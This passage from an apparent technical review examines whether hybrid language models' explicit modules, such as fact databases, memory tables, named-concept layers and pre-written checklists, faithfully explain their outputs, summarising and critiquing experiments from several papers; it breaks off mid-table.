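Designers can try to stop the weights from learning facts, instead of adding a memory and hoping that the network uses it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, with models that later papers call limited memory language models. They used a language model to find facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, which gave them a database of 54.6 million readable triples. They then inserted a database lookup before each of these facts in the training text. For example, a sentence about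 Napoleon's birth would contain a query for his birth date, the date that the database returned, and then the date from the original sentence.

Training normally penalizes a model for every token it fails to predict. Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty for the value that the database returns. The model still has to learn to write the query and to continue the sentence after the value, but training puts much less pressure on it to memorize the value itself. When the finished model writes a query, the system pauses the model, finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text.

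To see how much remained in the weights, Zhao and colleagues switched off the database. They used two measures: FactScore, which is the share of facts in a generated biography that a trusted source supports, and T-REx, which asks for the missing word in a factual statement. For a model with 382 million parameters, the results in percent were:

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0 | 52.0 |
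| Limited memory model, database on | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Limited memory model, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |

The model clearly depends on its database, but its T-REx score without the database was still about two-thirds as high, so it had either retained some facts in its weights or learned to guess them. To complete one of the statements, the model must give the occupation of an Indian man born in 1968, and "actor" would be a reasonable guess.

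An example biography from Zhao and colleagues shows the bypass. While writing about the footballer Ko Itakura, the model queried the database for the year he joined his club. The database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, but the model wrote "2013". It then queried the database for his competition debut, got "Uruguay" and wrote "2019 Copa América". Anyone can see that these details did not come from the lookups because the queries and results are readable, whereas a system that showed only the retrieved facts would hide this.

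In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested the same 382-million-parameter model one fact at a time. They asked each question three times: with the database intact, after deleting the fact and its equivalents under other names, and after the same deletion with retrieval also switched off. Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time when retrieval was off.

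This figure is hard to reconcile with the 38.5% on T-REx unless the two tests measure different things. Raeesi and Roed raised the scores of the tokens used in lookups so that the model would reliably make one, and with retrieval off, the lookup returned "unknown". After receiving "unknown", a model may not give an answer that its weights could have supplied. The audit is therefore better evidence that the model rarely answers from its weights when a lookup fails than that the weights contain no facts. The first point matters more for explaining answers, though.

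With retrieval on, the system still gave some deleted answers because it retrieved similar entries. After the researchers deleted the fact that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C., for example, the system could still find an entry giving Washington as the seat of the government of the United States. Deleted answers survived this way 0.7% of the time in the original database and 13.6% in one designed to contain many near-duplicates. These answers are still traceable, because the log records which entry the system retrieved. But someone who tests a single entry by deleting it could wrongly conclude that the answer came from the weights.

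The readable text queries in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models* work only for facts that fit into triples, and *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes them as brittle. *Co-LMLM* instead uses lists of numbers as queries, which lets it store a wider range of facts. A person can still read what it retrieves, but not its queries.

### Replacing the facts with false ones

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) ran a version of the missing test on a related design. They trained ordinary pretrained models, whose weights already contained many facts, to query a large knowledge base while writing. The system inserts the result directly into the answer. If a lookup fails, the model receives a failure signal and completes the sentence from its weights, so readers can tell where this has happened.

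The researchers chose 400 entities, from obscure to famous, and gave each one all the facts of another entity of the same type. For example, Paris might get London's population, area and location. They then asked 1,072 questions without changing the weights. The answers matched the false facts 96.1% of the time. When they put the same facts in the prompt of a model of the same size, the answers matched 87.3% of the time.

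The difference was largest for famous entities, which the weights store the most information about. For the most popular quarter of entities, KARLA's answers followed the false facts 95.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% when the false facts were in the prompt. The prompt figure depends partly on wording, but the drop for famous entities is what we would expect if the model sometimes answered from its weights instead of the prompt.

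KARLA does not need to remove facts from the weights to achieve this. Once the model has made the right query, the entry becomes the answer. Crespin and colleagues report that the remaining errors were mostly queries for the wrong entity or relation. This is strong evidence that the knowledge base's content controls answers to direct questions, and that the displayed entry is a faithful explanation of where such an answer came from.

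The control is weaker in longer texts. In the researchers' test passages about general knowledge, the knowledge base supplied 22% of the tokens directly, and the model wrote the rest, including the words that connect one fact to another. So even if the model retrieves the dates of a drought and a famine from the knowledge base, the claim that one caused the other may still come from its weights.

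### Lookup memories that nobody can read

A network can depend heavily on a separate memory that is of no use to a reader. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes such a memory, called Engram. At each position, Engram takes the last two or three tokens, such as the end of "Alexander the Great", and converts them with a fixed formula into row numbers in several large tables. Each row contains a learned list of numbers. The system joins the rows, transforms the result, multiplies it by a gate between 0 and 1, and adds it to the hidden state. The gate depends on how well the retrieved numbers fit the context, so the network can almost shut out a poor match.

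The tables contain no text, and different phrases can map to the same row. Cheng and colleagues show that the gate tends to open at the end of names and set phrases such as "the Milky Way", although they selected the gate values that best fitted this pattern. The gate shows where the network is using the memory, but not what the network gets from it.

When the researchers switched Engram off, the model retained only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, but 93% on C3, a test of reading comprehension. Some of the damage may have come from running the network in a state that never occurred in training. Even so, the contrast suggests much of the factual knowledge had moved into the memory.

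Testing a model with its memory removed can greatly exaggerate how much the memory added. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 50.7% on TriviaQA, while a model of the same size without Engram scored 48.8%. The second model had evidently stored similar facts in its ordinary weights. Engram changed where the knowledge was stored much more than it changed the amount, and people cannot read the knowledge in either place.

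*EngramEdit* (2026) provides more precise evidence that a model uses its memory. It changes facts by updating Engram's memory, then disables the updates for one fact. The edited answer mostly disappears, and on average the model goes back to favoring the original. Disabling the same number of unrelated updates has no effect, so the reversal depends on what the fact's own updates contain. ExplicitLM still needs this kind of control, although people can't read Engram's memory as they can ExplicitLM's.

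Engram has moved beyond the research prototype. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in its Engram tables, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies versions of Engram in DeepSeek and Qwen models. Developers have good reasons to use it that are unrelated to explanation, because a lookup takes very little computation and the tables can be stored in cheaper memory.

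### Reasoning from a fact that contradicts memory

Repeating a supplied fact is easier than working out what follows from it. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always repeated a single false sentence they were given, but a causal question usually requires a model to combine the supplied fact with others it has learned. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside what it learned about where Paris is while still using its knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

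They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with yes-or-no questions about causes, for which guessing would give 50%. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another. There were four kinds of assumption:

- **It agreed with what the model had learned.** The prompt gave heavy rain as a cause of flooding and asked whether rain damages infrastructure. Accuracy was between 90% and 100%.
- **It added something new.** Rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether rain improves his health. Accuracy was between 60% and 75%.
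- **It contradicted what the model had learned.** Rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether rain helps cacti grow. Accuracy was close to 50%.
- **It was irrelevant.** The prompt gave fatty food as a cause of heart attacks and asked whether rain leads to flooding. The models generally did well.

Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but helped only slightly with contradictions. These results are more than a year old, and newer models may do better. The standard prompt also invited the models to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which may have led some of them to use real-world knowledge. But a model that can repeat a false causal fact may still fail to reason from it.

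Yamin and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts, so they could control everything the models had learned. When they later trained these models on counterfactual questions, the models quickly learned to repeat whatever entity appeared in the assumption. This gives the right answer to the Eiffel Tower question, "Italy", but fails when the assumption is irrelevant to the tower, such as that New York is in Canada. The models never became good at ignoring such assumptions. When the researchers included counterfactual questions in the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type of question.

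A false-entry test that asks only for the edited fact would therefore be too easy for a system meant to explain causal reasoning, because a model that just copies its entries would pass. The test should also ask about consequences of the edited fact and include edits that should not change the answer. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) does part of this by changing facts in an external knowledge base and asking questions that take several steps to answer. Its system, KBEVO, did substantially better than Search-R1, a model trained to reason with a search engine. So models can learn to use edited facts in longer chains of reasoning, at least when the facts are in a separate store that they have learned to query.

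## A layer of named concepts before the output

A fact store helps explain only the parts of an answer that the model looked up. Some designers instead put a readable layer between the rest of the network and the output, so that the layer can help explain every word of the answer.

The idea comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. To identify a bird in a photo, for example, such a model might score concepts like "red breast" and "hooked beak", then predict the species from those scores alone. Its training photos are labeled with both concepts and species. If the last step is a weighted sum, a person can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction. A fixed list of concepts can't cover everything in ordinary text, so later versions added unlabeled concepts to capture what the named ones miss.

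*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent designs similar to this one. In 2025, Sun and colleagues used short concept lists for tasks such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. PRISM, from 2026, replaces named concepts with prototypes, each of which corresponds to a group of similar training examples. It builds each prediction from a mixture of these prototypes.

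Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, is much larger than these. It comes from Guide Labs, which sells this approach. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an invitation-only platform built on the model. All the results for Steerling-8B below are the company's own.

### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and is a diffusion language model, which means that it doesn't write strictly from left to right. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and repeatedly fills in the position it is most confident about. At each position, its 32 layers produce a final hidden state h, as in an ordinary model. The concept module then splits h into three lists of numbers:

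h = named concepts + unlabeled concepts + residual

There are 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unlabeled ones. A small network gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, and the module multiplies this by a list of numbers the model learned for that concept. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unlabeled concepts at each position. The residual is what remains of h after subtracting the sum for the named concepts and the sum for the unlabeled ones.

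The output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, so every logit splits in the same way:

logit = named share + unlabeled share + residual share

The named share splits further into one contribution per concept. For example, if "tobacco use" has an activation of 0.8, and full activation would add 1.5 to the logit of "cancer", the concept contributes 1.2.

Madsen and colleagues produced the named concepts with a pipeline called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. The researchers discarded the incoherent clusters, then had a language model name the rest and merge near-duplicates. A smaller model then labeled about 11 billion passages of training text. Most of the concepts are topics, with 38% of them in science, but about 80 describe tone and 38 refer to demographic groups.

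The labels apply to whole passages, so training has to combine the activations from separate tokens. It treats them as probabilities and calculates the chance that the concept appears at least once:

passage score = 1 − (1 − activation at token 1) × (1 − activation at token 2) × …

For two tokens with activations of 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Training pushes this score toward the passage's label, but a high activation at any one token is enough to make the score high, so the model doesn't learn from the label which word expresses the concept.

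### What the exact sum guarantees

The three shares always add up exactly to the logit, but this would be true of any list of concepts, however bad, because the residual is defined as the remainder. If someone replaced the learned numbers for every concept with random ones, the residual would change to make up the difference. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a split can be exact but "practically vacuous" if the residual contributes most of the logit.

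*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the module that had no residual and passed only the two concept sums to the output layer. When Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, it scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. They therefore kept the residual in Steerling-8B. The formula for Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the software for running the released model, also includes it, so the residual still contributes to the output after training.

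With the residual included, the three parts add up to h, so the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without the concept module. Suppose a logit of 6 consists of 2 from named concepts, 3 from unlabeled ones and 1 from the residual, and an experimenter sets all the named activations to zero. If the system recalculates the residual from its definition, the residual's contribution rises from 1 to 3 and the logit is still 6. If the experimenter freezes the residual instead, the logit falls to 4. The named concepts therefore have a direct effect of 2, but their overall effect is zero if the residual is recalculated.

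The module must therefore have influenced the finished model mainly by shaping h during training. Dropout randomly set part of the residual to zero, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% later. This was one source of pressure on the model to put useful information in the concepts, but the model could still pass information through the residual.

### How much goes through the concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure "concept contribution" by adding the absolute values of the named and unlabeled shares, then dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all three shares. The logit of 6 above would score (2 + 3) / 6, or 83%, even though named concepts supply only a third of it.

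In Steerling-8B, named and unlabeled concepts together accounted for an average of 85.1% of a prediction after the main training run, 87.6% after further training on better data, and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. The residual accounted for the rest, about 15%, 12% and 11%. The researchers don't report named and unlabeled concepts separately, so we can't tell how much of a typical prediction people can read.

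This gap is serious because the unlabeled concepts are trained to reproduce everything the named concepts leave out, which is h minus the numbers for the passage's correct named concepts. If they learned to do this perfectly, concept contribution would reach 100% however little the named concepts supplied. A rising score can therefore mean that unreadable information has moved from the residual into the unlabeled concepts.

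People can try to name the unlabeled concepts after training by looking at the tokens each one makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists examples including British spelling, typing errors and words for "you" in six languages. On a combined measure of coherence calculated from the model's own numbers, these concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named ones. A language model rated the two groups similarly for crispness and usefulness, so many of the unlabeled concepts may be readable. But their names are still guesses, which the named concepts were supposed to make unnecessary.

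The residual can also have a large influence even when the concept contribution is high. If the two concept shares are 5 and −4 and the residual's share is 1, the logit is 2 and the score is 90%, but half of the logit comes from the residual because the concept shares nearly cancel out. The score also doesn't show why one token beat another. If the concept shares are 2 and 3 for both "cancer" and "asthma", but the residual's share is 1 for "cancer" and 0 for "asthma", then "cancer" has the higher logit only because of the residual.

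A more direct test is to remove the residual from the finished model. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that this had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This result is compatible with the poor score of the model trained without a residual, because a model can need the residual during training but use it little afterward. The small effect is good evidence that the two sets of concepts together carry most of the information these benchmarks require. Testing whether the named concepts do so alone would require switching off the unlabeled ones as well.

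### The five conditions

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions. They correspond only roughly to the four premises of the argument for hybrids.

| Condition | What it requires | Closest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output | The answer depends on the module |
| Agreement | The stated contributions predict the effect of an intervention, within a chosen tolerance | The answer depends on the module |
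| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention | None, but tests need it to be reliable |
| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes what its concept encodes | People can read the module |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the residual is reported | Little of weight bypasses the module |

The premise about content needs both agreement and interpretation. Agreement can show that a particular concept raised the logit of "cancer" by 1.2, but showing that the concept was about tobacco also requires an accurate label.

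Coverage is a weaker condition than the premise about bypass, because it counts unlabeled concepts as part of the explanation. A reader can't interpret an unlabeled concept any more than the residual, so both bypass the explanation. Agreement also depends on the intervention, since it is exact if the edit holds the residual fixed but fails if the residual changes in response.

Validity addresses the problem of damaged text that Herrewijnen and colleagues raised. Steerling-8B was trained entirely to fill in blanks, so an experimenter can replace a word with a blank without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

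Adding a concept worked less well at first. To steer the model toward a topic, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's numbers to the hidden state in the later layers, before the concept module. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however strongly they added them. They attributed this to the absence of such additions in training, so they trained the model to activate the added concept and to favor words related to it.

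The steering evaluation covered 72 concepts and used a language model as the judge, with scores from 0 to 2. "After steering training" means at the end of the second training stage, which also included other changes.

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before steering training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
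| Steering, after steering training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering clearly changes what the model writes about, although the text is less fluent than when a prompt is used instead. This is evidence about the effect of adding a concept, but it doesn't show which concepts produced an answer without steering.

Suppressing a concept also gives weak evidence about the model's reasoning, because the method both pushes the hidden state away from the concept and directly lowers the logits of words associated with it. A model could stop writing "cigarette" while still relying on the fact that the patient smokes. A better test would be to switch off the named concept without penalizing those words, then ask the model a question whose answer depends on whether the patient smokes. If the answer still took smoking into account, the unlabeled concepts or the residual must also contain that information.

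### Do the labels fit?

Madsen and colleagues tested the labels on people in two stages. They first collected words that were unusually common in passages tagged with a concept. The measure is called lift:

lift = frequency of the word in tagged passages / frequency of the word in all passages

If "inhaler" made up 0.2% of the words in passages about asthma and 0.001% of the words overall, its lift would be 200. Nine people saw such word lists for 100 concepts, without the labels, and tried to name each concept. They judged the words to form a recognizable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent one in 17%.

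In the second stage, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. Labels borrowed from similar concepts scored only 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them, so the participants weren't approving every plausible name.

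This is good evidence that a language model can label a list of words at least as well as these participants. But the words came from passages that Atlas had tagged, not from tests of what activates the concepts inside Steerling-8B. The study therefore supports the labels as descriptions of the training data, though they could still misdescribe what the model learned to do with the concepts.

Two other measures do involve the model. In one, Mistral Small 3.1 rates how well the tokens that each concept makes more likely match the concept's label. The average rating after instruction training was 3.81 out of 5, where 3 means the tokens partly fit and 4 means they mostly fit. Mistral Small 3.1 also wrote the labels, so its ratings may have been lenient.

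The other measure is whether a concept becomes active in the right passages. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2%, which means that given one passage with a concept's label and one without, the model scores the labeled passage higher about 96% of the time. But the labels are loose. A language model rated the relevance of the labels Atlas gave to new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant only a weak or tangential connection. So Steerling-8B may be reproducing Atlas's labels accurately in cases where a person would say the concept is barely present.

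### Concept leakage

A concept can respond to the right topic and still carry information that its label doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues discuss this problem, called concept leakage, citing a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues. In their example, a concept labeled "sports" also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the logit would be correct, but a reader would attribute all of it to sports.

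Leakage happens because training rewards the model for predicting text as well as for matching labels. An activation can be 0.71 or 0.74, and both may count as "sports", so the model can encode something else in the difference. Koh and colleagues prevented this by training the concept scores separately and training the next step on the correct concepts instead of the model's own scores. But a language model has no correct labels when someone is using it, so it has to learn to use its own predictions.

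Madsen and colleagues compromised by substituting the correct concepts some of the time. For Steerling-8B, the rate started at 100% and fell to 50% in the main training run, then to zero in the next stage. In a smaller model, letting the rate fall to zero during the main run reduced the match between labels and tokens from about 3.7 to 2.6. Substitution therefore seems to help keep the labels matched to the tokens, but Steerling-8B was no longer trained with it by the end.

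They also penalized overlap between the named and unlabeled concepts, and later between the named concepts and the residual. The penalty detects only linear relationships, so the parts could still share information through nonlinear ones. The measured overlap between named and unlabeled concepts fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training but rose to 2.86 after instruction training.

Even perfect independence would not rule out leakage, since the "sports" concept could encode gender without any other part of the module doing so. A direct test would use pairs of passages that describe the same match and differ only in the players' gender. If the activation of "sports" changed consistently within pairs, and the change affected the model's output, the label would omit gender information that the model uses.

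### What the layer costs

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues compared it with six small open models, all more than a year old and trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. The gap was larger after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

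These comparisons can't isolate how much the concept module reduces performance, because the models also differ in their training data and design. For example, LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, scored 61.8% on the first set of benchmarks with about twice the computing power. The researchers also blanked out too much of the text in Steerling-8B's main training run, so the model lost some ability that they had to recover later.

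The better evidence comes from smaller models, both diffusion and ordinary left-to-right, that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the module. They fitted curves to show how prediction error falls as computing power increases, and error fell at least as fast with the module as without it. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that doesn't grow with scale.

That conclusion is plausible for the sizes they tested, but the evidence is weaker for large models. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest budget in the controlled comparison, and it has no version without the module for comparison. The curves predicted its error fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72, but this doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts would have been only slightly better. The fixed concept list also puts the smallest models at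 a disadvantage, because the module makes up most of their parameters. As the researchers note, this makes improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

The interpretability measures also improved with scale. Fits based on computing power alone predicted that Steerling-8B would have a concept contribution of 91.5% and a label-token match of 3.87. The actual figures after the second stage of training were slightly lower, at 87.6% and 3.77. Concept contribution includes unlabeled concepts, so its rise doesn't necessarily mean that larger models rely more on named ones.

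### Why a list of topics does not explain an inference

Suppose Steerling-8B answers a medical question, and the concepts "smoking" and "cancer" contribute most to the output. This may show that both concepts affected the answer, but it doesn't show which one the model represents as the cause of the other. A model that represented cancer as a cause of smoking could produce the same two top concepts, because the module explains a logit as a sum of contributions, which doesn't include causal relations between the concepts.

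A more specific label, such as "health effects of smoking", could help because it would indicate the direction of causation. But Atlas finds concepts by grouping tags that recur in ordinary text, so it is more likely to have a label for a familiar causal relation than for one a user has just described. Familiar relations are also the ones a model can most easily repeat without working anything out.

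Another limitation is that the module comes after all 32 layers, so any reasoning about how smoking affects the lungs happens before the concepts appear. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole network, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs' summary of the research, describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model".

Another tool estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the output by moving from a blank to the actual word in small steps and adding up the changes in the logit. Ismail and colleagues also apply this method to the concepts, to trace a chain from input words to concepts to output words. The method might show that the word "causes" mattered, but not what the model did with it.

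The other tool retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs said in its release announcement that these passages "drove" the output, but Madsen and colleagues claim only that they are similar to it. A retrieved article about smoking and cancer may have had no influence on the answer.

A list of concepts is better suited to finding influences that shouldn't be there than to ruling them out. If the list showed that a reference to a patient's ethnicity contributed heavily to a diagnosis, a doctor would have good reason to question the diagnosis. But if ethnicity weren't on the list, the doctor couldn't conclude that it had no effect, because it might have acted through an unlabeled concept, the residual or leakage.

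Researchers could test whether the list of named concepts captures the direction of a causal claim by giving the model pairs of invented patient notes. In one note, insomnia causes a patient's depression, and in the other, depression causes the insomnia. The model then chooses which condition to treat first. If its choice changes with the direction but the named concepts and their contributions stay nearly the same, the choice depends on something the list doesn't show.

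## Checklists and reasoning traces written before the answer

A sentence can state which of two conditions caused the other, which a list of active concepts doesn't show. If a model generates the claim that a patient's insomnia led to their depression and then recommends a treatment, a reader can see the causal claim and dispute it. The claim can also affect the recommendation, because the model predicts each token from the text before it, including the text it has already generated. Such text is an explicit module that the model generates anew for each question.

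Sometimes a designer fixes the form of the text in advance, for example as a checklist, a grading rubric or a database query. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) studies this practice, known as schema-guided reasoning. Part of its appeal is that people can edit the text as well as read it. A doctor who finds a wrong item in a model's diagnostic checklist can correct it and will expect the diagnosis to change to match. In the paper's experiments, the models' answers often failed to change as the edits required.

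### Edits with one correct result

It is hard to test free-form reasoning by editing it. If someone deletes a sentence from an argument about what caused a flood, the conclusion may or may not still follow. Somov and colleagues therefore chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written structure into the answer, so that every edit implies exactly one new answer:

- **Grading (RiceChem).** The model marks six to eight rubric items about a student's chemistry answer as true or false. The grade is the number of true items.
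- **Fact-checking (AVeriTeC).** The model answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim, and these determine whether the claim is supported or refuted.
- **Table checking (TabFact).** The model writes a formal query that checks a statement against a table. Running the query gives true or false.
- **Code (CRUXEval).** The model records the value of each variable as a short program runs, and the final values determine the output.

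The researchers tested 12 open models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model first wrote a structure and an answer. They then added an error to the structure if it was correct, or replaced it with the correct one if it was wrong. They kept the original question in the prompt, placed the edited structure at the start of the model's reply, and had the model write only the answer.

Two measures summarize the results:

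consistency before the edit = share of cases where answer = rule(structure)

consistency before and after = share of cases where answer = rule(structure) and new answer = rule(edited structure)

The first measure only shows that the answer agrees with the structure, which could happen because the model worked out both from the question. The second also requires the answer to change to match the structure when the structure is edited. The difference between the two measures is the share of cases in which the answer and the structure agreed before the edit but not after it.

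### One rubric, step by step

In one grading example, a student explained why removing a fifth electron from a silicon atom takes far more energy than removing the third or fourth. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric items as true and gave a 7. The researchers then changed one item, on whether the student correctly related potential energy to ionization energy, from true to false. The student's explanation was still in the prompt, but the model now gave a 6. A drop of exactly one point is better evidence that the grade depends on the checklist than just any change would be, since a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce it.

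A second student's answer shows why it matters to check that the grade matches the rubric both before and after the rubric is corrected. The model gave a 6 but marked only four items as true. Somov and colleagues nevertheless describe this rubric as supporting a 6. When the researchers substituted the correct rubric, which had two true items, the model gave a 2. The correction worked, but the case fails the combined measure because the model's first grade did not match its own rubric.

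### How often answers followed the edits

The table shows percentages averaged from the 12 models' individual results. The last column shows the share of initially consistent answers that were still consistent after the edit.

| Task | Consistent before | Consistent after | Consistent both times | Of those consistent before, still consistent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 63 | 58 | 46 | 72 |
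| Fact-checking | 70 | 55 | 46 | 65 |
| Table checking | 29 | 48 | 22 | 75 |
| Code | 46 | 30 | 23 | 49 |

Before rounding, the gap is about 18 points for grading and 24 for fact-checking and code. Somov and colleagues give a range of 18 to 23 points, which fits their data if we leave out the largest model. The gap for table checking is only 7 points because the models' answers rarely matched their own queries. Of the answers that did match, about a quarter failed to follow the edit, which is similar to the rate for grading.

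What the models wrote did affect their answers. In grading, they gave the exact new grade 58% of the time, with seven to nine possible grades. In fact-checking, they judged 82% of claims correctly without a checklist, but only about 60% when they had to fill one in first, so writing the checklist evidently changed many verdicts, mostly for the worse. Somov and colleagues call such structures "influential context", meaning that the text affects the answer without reliably determining it.

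They also found that putting an error into a correct structure usually changed the answer as expected more often than correcting a wrong one did. Fact-checking came closest to an exception. This is a problem for the doctor with the checklist, who wants to make corrections. However, the corrections were all for questions on which the model had already made a mistake, and these may have been harder than the questions used for the inserted errors. A correction can also change several items at once. A fairer comparison would switch between the correct structure and a wrong one on the same question.

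All of these models are much weaker than today's best, and Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode. The models also had to answer immediately after the edited structure, so they couldn't count the true items in writing. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes in applying the rules, but their answers wouldn't necessarily follow the structure, because a stronger model is also better at solving the problem without it.

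### Inability or bypass

An answer can fail to follow an edited structure in two ways. The model may use the structure but apply the rule incorrectly, for example by miscounting the true items, or it may bypass the structure and work out the answer from the question. Both failures would mislead a reader of the checklist, but better arithmetic would fix only the first.

Somov and colleagues tested this by giving eight of the models a tool that applies the rule. The model passes its structure to the tool, and the tool's result counts as the answer. After an edit, the model only has to pass on the edited structure instead of the original. Most gaps then fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were two small models on the grading task, Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points), which may have had trouble writing a correct tool call. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because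 the paper gives the starting gap for Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking as 63 points in this experiment and 41 in the main results.

They conclude that the gap is "largely computational". But the tool both applies the rule correctly and prevents the model from answering from the question, so its success can't show whether the failures came from misapplying the rule or from answering from the question. The other results are more helpful and point to different causes in different tasks.

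In grading, models seem to depart from their rubrics mainly because they can't apply them. They gave the correct grade only 27% of the time without a rubric, so they had no good alternative way to reach it. Small models often gave grades that didn't match their own unedited rubrics, but the gap shrank to between 6 and 13 points for the three largest models. Inability also seems to be at least part of the problem in table checking. Models seldom gave the result that their own queries implied, presumably because running a formal query without a computer is hard.

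The code results suggest that models bypass the trace. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, was consistent with its trace in 74% of cases before the edit but in only 16% both before and after, a gap of 58 points. The gap for Qwen-3 1.7B was 13 points. Somov and colleagues illustrate the task with a program that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace records an intermediate value of 4. If someone changes this to 7, the trace implies an output of 14, but a model that runs the program itself will answer 8. A model that can trace whole programs can surely double 7, so its failures are probably not due to inability.

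The answer 8 is also the program's true output, so a model that gives it is not reasoning badly. The model may have relied on its own trace until someone put an error in it. As with the fact table, the edit shows only which source the model follows when the two disagree.

The fact-checking results are harder to interpret. The models could usually judge the claim directly, so they could have bypassed the checklist. But some may have followed it and combined the yes and no answers differently than intended. The instructions required them to base the verdict on the checklist but gave no rule for combining the answers, so they had to infer one from a few examples.

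Using the tool also reduced average accuracy, from 59% to 50% on fact-checking, from 49% to 28% on table checking and from 40% to 30% on code. On true-or-false questions, 28% is worse than guessing, so many of the queries presumably failed to run. The rest of the loss may occur because the model can no longer bypass the structure it wrote. If it writes a wrong structure but gets the right answer from the question, forcing it to use the structure makes the answer wrong. Designers of knowledge graph systems face the same trade-off between accuracy and making the model use the structure.

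When a tool computes the verdict from a checklist that the model filled in, the checklist explains how the tool reached the verdict but not how the model chose its answers. The model could settle on a verdict first and then choose answers to fit. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug caused a patient's rash, and the checklist includes whether the rash began after the first dose and whether anything else could explain it. Even if the tool combines the answers perfectly, most of the causal reasoning goes into judgments such as whether a recent infection could explain the rash, and the checklist records only a yes or no. Formal causal solvers can do more of the calculation, but a model still has to supply their input.

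### Telling or training models to follow the structure

A model has no particular reason to follow a checklist with an obvious error unless it is told to. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two stronger prompts. In one, they warned the model that someone might have altered the structure and told it to prioritize the structure over the original context. In the other, which was stronger still, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

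On average, the strongest prompt raised consistency before and after by about 3 points in grading and 6 in fact-checking, but the results varied widely between models. In fact-checking, Qwen-3 32B rose from 50% to 76% and Llama-3.1 70B from 59% to 75%, so for at least some larger models, part of the original gap came from the earlier prompt not making clear that the checklist should take priority. Qwen-3 8B, however, fell from 31% to 21%, and Qwen3-235B fell from 10% to 1%, with its accuracy dropping to zero. Guessing between two verdicts would be right about half the time, so its answers were probably in a form the researchers' software couldn't read.

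Somov and colleagues also trained two models with pairs of responses to edited structures. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edit and the other kept the original answer. This technique, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other one. The results for Qwen-3 8B, in percent, were:

| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after |
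|---|---|---|
| Grading | 63 → 86 | 52 → 73 |
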